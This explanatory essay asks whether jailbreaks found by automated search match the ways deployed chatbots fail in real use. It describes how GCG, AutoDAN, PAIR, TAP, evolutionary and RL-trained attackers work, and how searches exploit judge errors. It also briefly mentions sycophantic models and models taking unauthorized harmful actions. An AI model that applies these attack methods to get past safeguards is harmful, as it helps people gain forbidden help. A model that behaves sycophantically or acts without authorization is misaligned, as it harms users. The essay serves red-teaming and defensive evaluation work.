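# Are failures found by automated search representative of how deployed AI models fail?

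## What is being compared, and what "representative" can mean

Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants built on large language models forbid some uses of them, and try to find inputs that make a model break these rules before outsiders do. Much of this search is automated. A program proposes prompts, scores the model's replies and keeps the highest-scoring prompts, and the developer then trains the model, or the software that screens its traffic, on the results. A search-found failure is an input, found by such a program, that makes the model do something its developer forbids. Fixing these failures can make people safer only to the extent that they are related to the failures that occur in real use, and the two can look very different on the surface.

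*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) started with a question that a chat model would refuse, such as how to build a bomb, and added a suffix of arbitrary tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). An optimizer then swapped tokens in the suffix until the model answered. The finished suffix is usually gibberish. *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026) described a different kind of evidence, prompt logs that criminals had accidentally left exposed online. Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group that collected the logs, found that the criminals had mostly typed plain sentences such as "I'm allowed to do this", and the assistant had then complied.

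Both inputs got a model to give forbidden help. They look very different, but they might exploit the same weakness or serve the same purpose. Whether that is enough to make the discovered failure representative depends on what a developer intends to do with it.

### The protections around a deployed chatbot

"Red teaming" means deliberately attacking something to find its weaknesses. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) ask red teamers to distinguish between a model, a product and a system. The model is the trained neural network, the product is an application that runs on it, and the system is the product together with its monitoring, staff and users. Protections exist at all three levels.

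The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and the topic alone seldom determines which ones. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence while still answering historical, factual or preventive questions about it, so refusal depends on what a request is for. The company that runs a product can also write a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a math tutor for children and a brainstorming aid for novelists may run on similar models but need different rules.

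A filter is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes filters that detect likely misuse and keep the main model from responding. Flagged requests about hacking or biology went to a less capable model instead. Anthropic set the filters cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, ChatGPT users who trigger the automatic checks typically see a warning or get no reply.

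Developers also monitor accounts over time. At OpenAI, automated tools flag suspicious activity, trained reviewers read the flagged conversations in context, and the company closes accounts it finds in serious breach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for a model with strong hacking skills, says the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

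An automated search against the bare model faces different obstacles from a criminal using a paid account, even when the model is the same. An input that makes the model fail on its own may therefore not work against the deployed product.

### Jailbreaks, payloads and patches

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits such a prompt into an exploit, which is the wording meant to get past the training, and a payload, which is the harmful question or instruction. The paper's example is a template from 2023 that tells ChatGPT to act as a version of itself in "Developer Mode" and ends with a blank for the user's own question. The exploit stays the same whether someone fills the blank with a request for a phishing e-mail or for malware. The paper counts a jailbreak as universal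 if it works with any payload. An exploit written around one request is harder to reuse or share.

Usage of "payload" varies. In *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, it means the whole adversarial input. The split that Piet and colleagues make is more useful for a comparison because it separates how an attacker got in from what the attacker wanted. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) also distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to turn the agent against its user. An injection may still carry a jailbreak.

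A patch is any change a developer makes to a model, filter or product in response to failures it has found, such as another round of training, new examples for a classifier, or a tighter limit on some accounts. Developers then test their patches. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra, describes running jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against the new model, along with new automated attacks. Rerunning old jailbreaks can show that the old failures are still fixed, but not that the patch prevents any others.

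### Attack success rate

Much of the evidence comes as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, lay out the parts. A tester starts with a set of forbidden requests, $P_1$ to $P_n$. The attack $\tau$ turns each request into a new prompt, and the model $L$ replies. A judge $J$, which may be a person or a program, marks the reply 1 if it counts as a success and 0 if not. In the simplest case, with one attempt per request, the rate is

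$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big).$$

Any of these parts can move the number while the model stays as safe or unsafe as it was.

The number of tries is the clearest example. Many studies count a request as broken if any one of $K$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt works with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one works is $1-(1-p)^K$, which is 0.98 for $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$. The 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues analyzed. One method drew 392 replies per request and scored 0.89, while the other had only a single final reply judged per request and scored 0.31, so the scores do not show which method is better.

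Judges also make errors. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the practice of the time and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock phrases ("I'm sorry", "I cannot" and so on), so nonsense could count as harmful help. Testers have since moved toward classifiers and written rubrics, but these make errors too. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each fail on half of the attacks and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge is more likely to call a reply harmful when it comes from one model than from the other. The requests are not always harmful either. One test set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

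The formula also doesn't account for how often anyone tries the attack. Wang and colleagues imagine a red team that writes a single jailbreak, finds that it works, and reports a failure rate of 100%. If the team had also tried 99 jailbreaks that didn't work, it would have reported 1% for the same model with the same vulnerability.

### Four senses of "representative"

A failure found by automated search is representative if it resembles the failures that occur in deployment. It may resemble them in some respects and not in others, and the respects that matter here are form, cause, the harm sought, and frequency.

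*Form* is wording. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) lists disguises for a request for help with a phishing e-mail. One splits the revealing words into fragments, another shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and a third drops vowels. The results look nothing alike, so a filter trained to recognize the wording of one could easily miss the others.

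Two inputs share a *cause* if they work through the same weakness inside the model. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, catalogues attack techniques separately from the weaknesses they exploit. A cipher and a translation into another language differ in form, but according to the survey both can exploit a gap between what the model can decode and what surface-level filtering looks for. Cause is the hardest of the four to establish because the prompt doesn't show it. Hong and colleagues warn that their labels do not prove causation.

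The *harm sought* is a property of the payload. A search may break a model on requests for bomb-making instructions while the people who misuse that model mostly want help with fraud. Harms also differ in severity. Wang and colleagues say that one reply with instructions for a biological weapon may be more serious than a hundred minor violations.

*Frequency*, unlike the other senses, applies only to a collection of failures. A collection is representative in this sense when the kinds of failure occur in it in roughly the same proportions as in use. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to specify a probability distribution over attackers' goals and draw their requests from it. Testers still have to decide what to count, because attempts, successes and harm done may all be distributed differently. Piet and colleagues restricted their study to jailbreaks written by people, on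 the grounds that optimized ones are less prevalent, cost more and take more expertise. That is a judgment about frequency, and it leaves open whether optimized and handwritten jailbreaks share a cause.

A failure can easily be representative in one sense but not in another. If a request for a phishing e-mail has the gibberish suffix attached, the harm sought is realistic, but the form is unlike anything a fraudster would type. Or a language model attacking another might invent a story about an authorized security test and use it to carry a bomb-making request from a standard list. The form is then realistic, but the harm sought doesn't fit it, since people who tell that story usually want help with hacking. If the attacking model wrote ten thousand versions of the story, their number would reflect the search's scoring rule, not how many people tell it.

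The sense of "representative" that should matter to a developer depends on the patch. A filter that recognizes known wordings needs found failures that match real ones in form. Retraining meant to remove a weakness needs them to match in cause, but not in form. When a developer is deciding what to fix first, the match in harm and frequency matters.

### Three populations of real failure

Failures "in the wild" occur when people use deployed systems for their own purposes, rather than when researchers test them. These failures are also varied, because people's purposes differ a good deal.

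Some people test the rules casually, mainly to see them broken rather than to get a particular output. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 into 2024, let visitors post jailbreak templates and vote for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues had to add payloads to some of the jailbreaks they collected because the originals had none.

A person who deliberately misuses a model wants the harmful output and will use any exploit that produces it. These failures are hard to recognize from the text alone. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that models are in a difficult position because they also have to support people who look for software vulnerabilities for a living. When a user claims to be authorized, helping them is a failure if the claim is false and good service if it is true, and a judge that reads only the prompt and the answer cannot tell which it is.

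Models can also misbehave toward users who aren't attacking them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sycophantic model that endorses a vulnerable user's distorted view of the world. OpenAI plans separately for a model that takes harmful actions nobody authorized, with no malicious user involved. These failures require neither a jailbreak nor a payload, so a search for jailbreaks isn't designed to find them, though a developer could design a search that is. Prompt injection belongs partly to both categories, because the attacker is a third party rather than the user.

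A collection of failures can represent one of these populations well and the others badly. Templates from a sharing site may be a fair sample of what hobbyists try but a poor guide to fraud, and evidence about either may be irrelevant to sycophancy.

Two questions follow. In what sense, if any, do the failures that automated searches find match those of some real population? When does patching those failures lower real risk? Answering one question does not settle the other. A search might find the exact sentence that criminals use, but the patch might block only that sentence and leave them free to rephrase it. A search might also find gibberish that no one would ever type, and patching that failure might remove a weakness that plain-language attacks also depend on.

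A patch's success is measured by its coverage, the share of real expected harm it removes. Developers' published figures do not give coverage directly. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Inferring harm from these rates would require knowing whose attacks the evaluations resemble. *GPT-Red* (2026), on an automated attacker from the same company, acknowledges this difficulty. Some of its test attacks come from language models and so are closer to what its own training procedure produces, while others come from human red teamers.

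## How gradient, evolutionary and model-driven searches find failures

An automated search has an objective that scores candidate inputs, a space of inputs it may try, a step that turns old candidates into new ones, and a stopping rule. Most published objectives reward only making the model fail. With such an objective, any resemblance between the results and what people type must come from another part of the design, such as the starting text or the language model that writes the candidates.

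Gradient search uses the model's derivatives to decide which tokens of a prompt to change. Evolutionary search mutates and recombines a population of prompts and keeps the ones that score best. In model-driven search, one language model writes and revises attacks on another. Researchers still build on the basic designs from 2023 and 2024, but newer systems also evolve whole conversations or train the attacking model by reinforcement learning.

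### Gradient search

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the algorithm that produced the gibberish suffixes described earlier. GCG keeps the forbidden request fixed and changes only the suffix, which was 20 tokens long in the paper's main experiments.

A forbidden request has many possible answers, so there is no single text for the search to aim at. GCG aims at the opening of the reply instead. For the bomb question, the target is an agreeing phrase, "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". Write $x$ for the whole prompt, suffix included, and $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_H$ for the tokens of the agreeing phrase. The loss is the negative log-probability of that phrase,

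$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p\big(y^*_j \mid x,\, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1}\big),$$

and the search looks for the suffix that makes it smallest. The bet is that a model that has started to agree will carry on. The phrase repeats the request because a bare "Sure" would be too easy to get. A suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also produce it.

Tokens are discrete, so the search can't adjust the suffix by small amounts. Testing every replacement at every position would take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model per step. GCG uses derivatives to draw up a shortlist. It represents the token at position $i$ as a vector with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and computes the derivative $g_{i,v}$ of the loss with respect to each entry $v$. Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ then changes the loss by roughly

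$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,u},$$

so the tokens with the most negative derivatives look most promising. The estimate is crude, because swapping a token is a large change and derivatives describe small ones. GCG therefore shortlists 256 replacements for each of the 20 positions, picks 512 of these 5,120 swaps at random, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the best. It stops after 500 steps, or 256,000 evaluations.

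The loss does not reward readable text, and almost all sequences of 20 tokens are nonsense, so the search will nearly always end on nonsense. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that simple software can detect such text by checking how low a probability a language model assigns it.

The loss also doesn't reward a useful answer, since it covers only the opening. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that a model can produce the entire agreeing phrase and then continue with something safe. The loss can also make a model look safer than it is, because if the model naturally agrees in different words, the optimizer has to force an unfamiliar phrase on it. In one of their experiments, a mistake about a whitespace token in the target lowered GCG's success rate by 28%.

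The fixed phrase also affects which failures the search finds. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the prompts that break a model as a region that gradient search can only partly reach. Requiring the exact phrase shrinks the reachable part further and favors prompts that work only on the model under attack. When they relaxed this requirement, prompts found on one model worked on others much more often.

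Searching for longer can have the same narrowing effect. The GCG team optimized a suffix on four open models and tested it on others. Success on the other models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, while the loss on the original four levelled off. A suffix from late in a run may therefore reflect the quirks of the models it was tuned on more than a weakness that models share. Some suffixes still worked on other models. Counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the team broke 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but 2.1% on Claude 2.

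GCG also misses failures outside its space of allowed inputs. It adds a suffix to a request but never changes the request's own words. One member of the team took the requests that had resisted the suffixes on GPT-3.5 and reworded them slightly by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then worked.

### Evolutionary search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each one for fitness, and builds the next generation by recombining and altering the best. AutoDAN uses this method to search for jailbreaks. It is named after "Do Anything Now", a family of handwritten prompts in which users tell ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. AutoDAN starts from one such prompt and has a language model rewrite it many times to make the first population.

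In each generation, the fittest prompts survive unchanged. To fill the remaining places, the algorithm draws parent prompts at random, with odds that rise exponentially with fitness, and swaps sentences between them. The language model then rewrites some of the offspring. The algorithm also gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and uses high-scoring words to replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. The search stops when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or when it runs out of iterations.

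AutoDAN's fitness score is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so the two methods pursue the same objective. AutoDAN produces English rather than GCG's gibberish because it starts from a handwritten prompt and uses a language model to rewrite it. Liu and colleagues consider it imperative to stay close to the original prompt, which has already worked somewhere. This narrows the search, so most of what AutoDAN finds will be variants of a jailbreak that a person wrote earlier.

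Starting material also limits other methods. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) mapped the output of several methods by meaning and found that it overlapped heavily with the harmful requests the methods had started from. AutoRed instead gives an attacker model a description of a person, with no starting request, and has it write a harmful instruction from that person's point of view. Language models generated the descriptions from web text, so the descriptions widen the range of requests but aren't evidence of which people make such requests, or how often.

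*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) builds variety into the search. It adapts MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. The basic version, which *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes step by step, picks a stored solution at random, alters it, and identifies the result's kind. It stores the result if it has no solution of that kind or if the result scores higher than the stored one. Rainbow Teaming stores prompts in a grid, with categories of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another, and a second model compares the result with the prompt already there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) attributes the method's efficiency to the fact that a prompt that works for planning a crime may need only small changes to work for hacking.

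A full grid holds one prompt per cell, however many people use that kind of attack, so it doesn't show how common each kind is. A developer can still use it to check that a patch works against many kinds of attack.

A current example evolves conversations. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues have an attacker model write a dialogue that leads up to the forbidden request, including replies that the target never gave. The program sends the whole dialogue to the target at once, and a judge scores the answer from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (a guide that a novice could follow). To produce the next version, the attacker sees up to two earlier dialogues with their scores and the judge's reasons. It also gets one of five instructions for framing the conversation, such as giving the assistant a professional role or diagnosing a process that went wrong. The program groups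 earlier dialogues by score and picks group $i$ with probability

$$p_i = 0.9\,\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}} + \frac{0.1}{K},$$

where $s_i$ is the group's score, $K$ is the number of groups, and a smaller $\tau$ favours high scores more strongly. The last term gives even low-scoring groups some chance, so that the search doesn't settle on one template too early.

The search ends at a score of 5 or after 100 attempts. The team tested it on 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard list of forbidden requests. Against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, it reached a score of at least 4 on 90% of requests within 100 attempts, but on only 40% within ten. Account monitoring that cut an attacker off after ten attempts would therefore have prevented many of these successes.

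Most users can't carry out these attacks in their original form, because a chat window doesn't let them write the assistant's side of the conversation. Averaged over four target models, the full dialogue scored at least 4 on 97.5% of requests, the same text pasted into a single message on 73.5%, and the final request alone on 37.5%. A large part of the effect therefore came from the content of the story, which any user can type.

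### Language models as attackers

Model-driven search began with the observation that people often jailbreak chatbots by persuasion, which a language model can imitate. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model receives a forbidden request and writes a prompt meant to get the target model to answer it. A judge then labels whether the target's reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker uses the prompt, reply and verdict to write suggested improvements and a new prompt. The main experiments run 30 of these exchanges in parallel for up to three rounds each and stop at the first success, so each request takes at most 90 queries.

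PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against the open model Vicuna, 48% against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2. It searches only the kinds of prompts its attacker model tends to write, so the prompts are readable.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker writes several variations of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before the target sees them, then scores the target's replies to the rest, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Without branching, when the attacker wrote only one variation per round, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Pruning mainly reduces the number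 of queries. Newer methods still build on TAP, including *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026). Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, applies a similar loop to misconduct in general, and OpenAI has trained attackers against agents that browse the web.

The ideas in an attacker model's prompts come from the human writing it was trained on and from its instructions, which usually contain human advice. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for PAIR, based on logical appeal, endorsement by an authority, and role-play, each with examples and reasons why they might work. The resulting attacks are types that people already use.

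*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) reports that automated pipelines do not come up on their own with several strategies that people discovered, such as putting a request in the past tense or splitting it into pieces. Once someone has found such a strategy, it tends to work on many models. Human testers, in turn, often miss the unnatural inputs that gradient search finds.

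### Trained attackers and their shrinking repertoire

PAIR's attacker carries nothing it learns from one request to the next. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so the kinds of attack that worked become more likely on every request. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defending model against each other in three runs, rewarding the attacker only for success. During training, the attacker's success kept rising, but its attacks on a given request became more similar. The average distance between them, measured in a numerical representation of meaning, fell to between 61% and 63% of its original value.

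A follow-up, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the source of the narrowing. In each iteration the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 forbidden requests. A judge gives attack $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and training weights the attack by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the 16 attacks on that request. Attacks with positive weight become more likely and attacks with negative weight less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the program gives them zero weight and the attacker learns nothing from them. No term in the formula rewards trying something different.

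The attacker's range of attacks narrowed sooner against a fixed defender than against a learning one, which counts against the explanation that the defender caused the narrowing by learning to block other attacks. After 12 iterations, the spread of its attacks was 50% of the original against the fixed defender and 89% against the learning one. By iteration 24, both were a little above half. From the first iteration on, successful attacks were less varied than attacks in general, so rewarding success alone pulled the attacker toward a narrower set.

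By the end of the run with a learning defender, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded roughly 60% of the time, while attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time. Training had turned a modest advantage in success rate into a large majority of the attacks. A developer who only counted attacks would wrongly conclude that this one opening was almost the only danger.

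The favourite strategy seems to have come from the attacker model itself. Tava gave it no strategies or examples, yet hypothetical framing grew from about 7% of attacks to between 41% and 74% in the three original runs. The evidence on causes is limited because each condition ran only once, with a mid-sized attacker and a small defender. Large developers' attackers may concentrate on one strategy more or less than this.

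Some researchers now reward variety as well. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker extra reward for strategies that are rare among its current attempts and for wording that differs from its other attacks. Only attacks that work well enough are eligible, so the attacker can't earn the bonus with new attacks that fail. The trained attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest rival methods. The most effective strategies varied by target model. Fictional settings were the main weakness of GPT-5 mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 was more exposed to requests for stepwise instructions. A set of attacks collected against one model can therefore be misleading about which attacks are dangerous for another.

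Variety may also help an attacker succeed on kinds of requests it did not train on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity reward raised success on such requests and slightly lowered it on the kinds the attacker had trained on, though the reward made training collapse with some settings. Neither reward is based on data about real use. Song and colleagues spread their attacks over a list of strategies that researchers compiled, and the list does not distinguish rare strategies from common ones.

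### Access, queries and cost

The searches require different things from the target, which determines who can run them. The query counts below are the methods' defaults or reported averages.

| Search | Access to the target | Queries to the target per request | Other costs | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (2023) | Weights and derivatives | About 256,000 evaluations of the loss | 500 derivative calculations | Usually gibberish |
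| AutoDAN (2023) | Probabilities of chosen reply tokens | At least one evaluation per prompt per generation | A language model for rewriting | Readable, close to the original jailbreak |
| PAIR (2023) | Replies only | At most 90; 10 to 56 on average per success | Under $0.03 and 34 seconds per success on Vicuna | Readable |
| TAP (2023) | Replies only | 28.8 on average against GPT-4 | Attacker and evaluator models | Readable |
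| ContextualJailbreak (2026) | Replies, and the option to send simulated turns | At most 100 | An attacker model and two judge models | Readable dialogue |
| CoFiBreak (2026) | Replies from a model used for training | 10 attempts in the main tests | Training in advance, then little per attack | Readable conversation |

PAIR and GCG differ less in computation than in query counts. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR, limited to 60 attempts, can require 60,000 runs of a model per request, because the attacker and the target each produce their replies one token at a time. This is about a quarter of GCG's 256,000, whereas the query counts differ by a factor of thousands. GCG can also succeed with far fewer steps than its default.

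The relevant measure depends on who is searching. A developer testing its own model pays for computation and has full access to the weights. An outsider attacking a deployed product has to worry about queries, since the company could notice any of them. Trained attackers suit an outsider well because they can be trained against a model that nobody monitors and then write attacks quickly. Song and colleagues report that locally run ones take 0.03 to 0.21 seconds per attack, compared with 2.6 to 3.6 seconds for methods that prompt a model repeatedly.

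### How capable the attacker is

The failures a model-driven search finds also depend on how capable the attacker is relative to the target. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target on 50 HarmBench requests. They first undid the attacker models' safety training so that the models wouldn't refuse to take part. The attackers used PAIR and Crescendo, with up to 25 attempts per request. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates over several turns.

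As a measure of general capability they took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An attacker that scores 62% facing a target that scores 85% has a gap $\delta$ of about −1.2. For each target, the logit of the success rate is roughly linear in $\delta$, so the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. It is high when the attacker scores at least as well as the target and falls steeply once the target scores higher. Three early Llama models were exceptions, resisting strong attackers far better than their general scores would suggest. Attackers' scores in social science predicted their success better than their scores in science and mathematics, which fits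 the idea that these attacks are a form of persuasion.

When a search finds no failures, the model may therefore be safe, or the attacker may have been too weak. The curve also implies, as Panfilov and colleagues forecast, that human testers will find fewer and fewer failures as models improve.

Results from 2026 complicate that picture. In ContextualJailbreak, an 8-billion-parameter attacker broke a target with about 120 billion parameters on 90% of requests. Forty of its most harmful attacks were sent unchanged to newer models and other companies' models. They scored at least 4 on 70% of requests with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Flash, but on only 17.5% with Claude Opus 4.7. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker against a model of the same size, and it broke Claude Opus 4.6 within ten attempts on 71% of requests from AdvBench, another standard list. The two Claude results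 come from different models, requests and judges, so they do not conflict.

The attackers in these searches had help that those in the 2025 study lacked. Song and colleagues' attacker was specially trained. In ContextualJailbreak, the small attacker received feedback on what to improve from a judge, gpt-oss-120b, which was also the hardest target. The capability-gap curve may still hold for attackers that have only a prompt and a few tries. But an attacker's general test score is a poor predictor of what it can do with training, a long record of earlier attempts, or advice from a stronger model.

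### How a search exploits its judge

A judge's errors do more damage in a search than in an ordinary test, because the search selects for them. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 labeled 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 7% of the real jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, wrongly flagged 7% and missed 47%. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard for PAIR because they considered avoiding false alarms more important.

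Repeated attempts produce more false successes as well as more real ones. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, 90 attempts give a 60% chance of at least one false success on a request that the model never answers.

PAIR's results show that Llama Guard's errors are not independent. If they were, a 7% error rate over 90 chances would produce a false success on almost every request, but PAIR's measured success rate was 4% on Llama 2 and zero on Claude 2. Llama Guard must rarely mistake a plain refusal for a jailbreak, so its errors presumably fall on replies that engage with the topic without giving real help. A search steers toward those replies because it keeps whatever scores well, and a prompt that produces alarming but useless text scores as well as one that produces working instructions.

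AutoDAN's check for refusal phrases is even easier to pass. Such checks can also miss successful attacks. The phrase list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* includes the word "illegal", so a complete set of criminal instructions would count as a refusal if it included a warning that the act is illegal.

Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used classifiers as judges on more than five million replies and found that an attack's success rate could differ by up to 25% depending on the judge. They recommend checking a sample of successes by hand. Another safeguard is to use separate judges to guide the search and count the results, as Panfilov and colleagues did. Song and colleagues swapped the judge in their attacker's reward and got similar success and diversity, which makes it less likely that the attacker had only learned to exploit one judge's errors.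 Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used a single judge configuration throughout and list its possible bias as a limitation.

Jailbreaks that the judge misses also distort a collection, unless the misses are random, in which case they only slow the search. When a judge regularly fails to recognize one kind of harmful reply, its scores don't steer the search toward that kind, and a developer who trains a filter on the results will have no examples of it, however often it occurs in use.

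## Why the failures a search finds can differ from the ones users meet

Even with a perfect judge, a search would return a skewed collection of failures. It keeps the inputs that are best at causing failures, and how well an input does this is a poor guide to how often anyone tries it. How much the skew matters depends on how much harm each kind of failure does in real use.

### A formula for real risk

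Sort the ways of making a model misbehave into families, such as invented cover stories, role-play personas and optimized strings. For each family $f$, let $a_f$ be the number of attempts per million conversations, $s_f$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h_f$ the average harm a success does. The expected harm per million conversations is then

$$R = \sum_f a_f\, s_f\, h_f.$$

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) uses a shorter version, the probability of an attack times its cost. Separating attempts from success is useful because a search measures only success. Harm enters the search's objective, if at all, through the list of forbidden requests and the judge's scoring rule.

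Some invented numbers show how much this can matter.

| Family | Attempts per million conversations | Success probability | Harm per success | Contribution to $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover stories | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| Personas | 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 |
| Optimized strings | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |

A search that ranks failures by success would list the optimized strings first, as the model's worst problem, even though they contribute the least risk. Blocking all of them would remove 0.09 out of 25.09, or about 0.4% of $R$, while blocking every cover story would remove 80%.

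Now suppose that the few people who make the effort to use an optimized string want something much worse than the others do, so that each of their successes counts 1,000 instead of 1. The strings then contribute 90 of the roughly 115 in $R$, so blocking them removes 78% of it. They account for more than half of all harm once the weight per success exceeds about 278. Two developers could therefore agree on every attempt count and success rate but disagree about what to patch first, because they make different assumptions about who uses the strings and why.

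### Coverage and overfitting

In these terms, the coverage of a patch is

$$C = \frac{R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}}.$$

Developers can rarely calculate this, since they don't know $a_f$ and $h_f$ with any precision. They can more easily measure how far a patch lowers the success rate on a given set of prompts. If the rate falls from $s$ to $s'$, the relative drop is $D = 1 - s'/s$. Overfitting is the gap between the drop on the failures that went into the patch and the drop on real failures that the developer held out, meaning kept aside while building it:

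$$O = D_{\text{found}} - D_{\text{real}}.$$

Suppose a developer trains a model to resist optimized attack strings. The strings' success rate falls from 90% to 9%, a relative drop of 90%. The success rate of held-out cover stories from real users falls from 50% to 40%, a relative drop of 20%. Overfitting, measured as the difference between the two drops, is 0.7, which is large.

The patch may still be worth having. With all harm weights set to 1, the modest improvement on cover stories removes 4 out of 25.09, or 16% of $R$, while the large improvement on strings removes about 0.3%. Nearly all of the benefit comes from a side effect on a family that the search did not explore. A patch that stopped new strings as reliably as old ones but did nothing else would have a coverage of 0.4%.

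So it matters where the held-out failures come from. A developer who holds out some of the failures the search found can check that the model hasn't just memorized the rest, but can't tell from this whether the patch helps when people use the model.

### When attackers switch methods

The calculations so far assume that people give up when a patch blocks their method. Some will try another one instead, which criminologists call displacement. If a share $m$ of the people using family $f$ move to a family where attempts succeed with probability $s'$, and they want the same thing as before, a patch that blocks $f$ completely removes only

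$$a_f\, h_f\,(s_f - m\,s').$$

Suppose half the string users switch to cover stories in the version of the example where they seek harm weighted 1,000. They still cause $0.05 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 25$ units of harm, so the patch removes 57% of $R$ instead of 78%. If all of them switch, the patch still removes 35%, because cover stories work less often than strings do.

Displacement can also cause a patch to increase $R$. This would happen if a developer blocked cover stories and more than 56% of the people using them switched to optimized strings. Such a large shift is unlikely while strings are hard to make, but much more likely if somebody posts one that works.

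The main objection to patching by past frequency is that the numbers in the $a_f$ column reflect people's choices, which can change. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, assume that attackers weigh costs against benefits and attack only when the benefits are greater. A person who values success at $b$ would then use a method that costs $c_f$ only if $s_f\, b > c_f$. Gradient search is costly for whoever runs it, but it produces text that others can paste at no cost.

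Suppose publicity raised the use of optimized strings from 0.1 to 50 attempts per million conversations. Even at the ordinary harm weight of 1, their contribution would rise from 0.09 to 45, which is 64% of the new total. A developer relying on the previous month's logs would have ranked them last.

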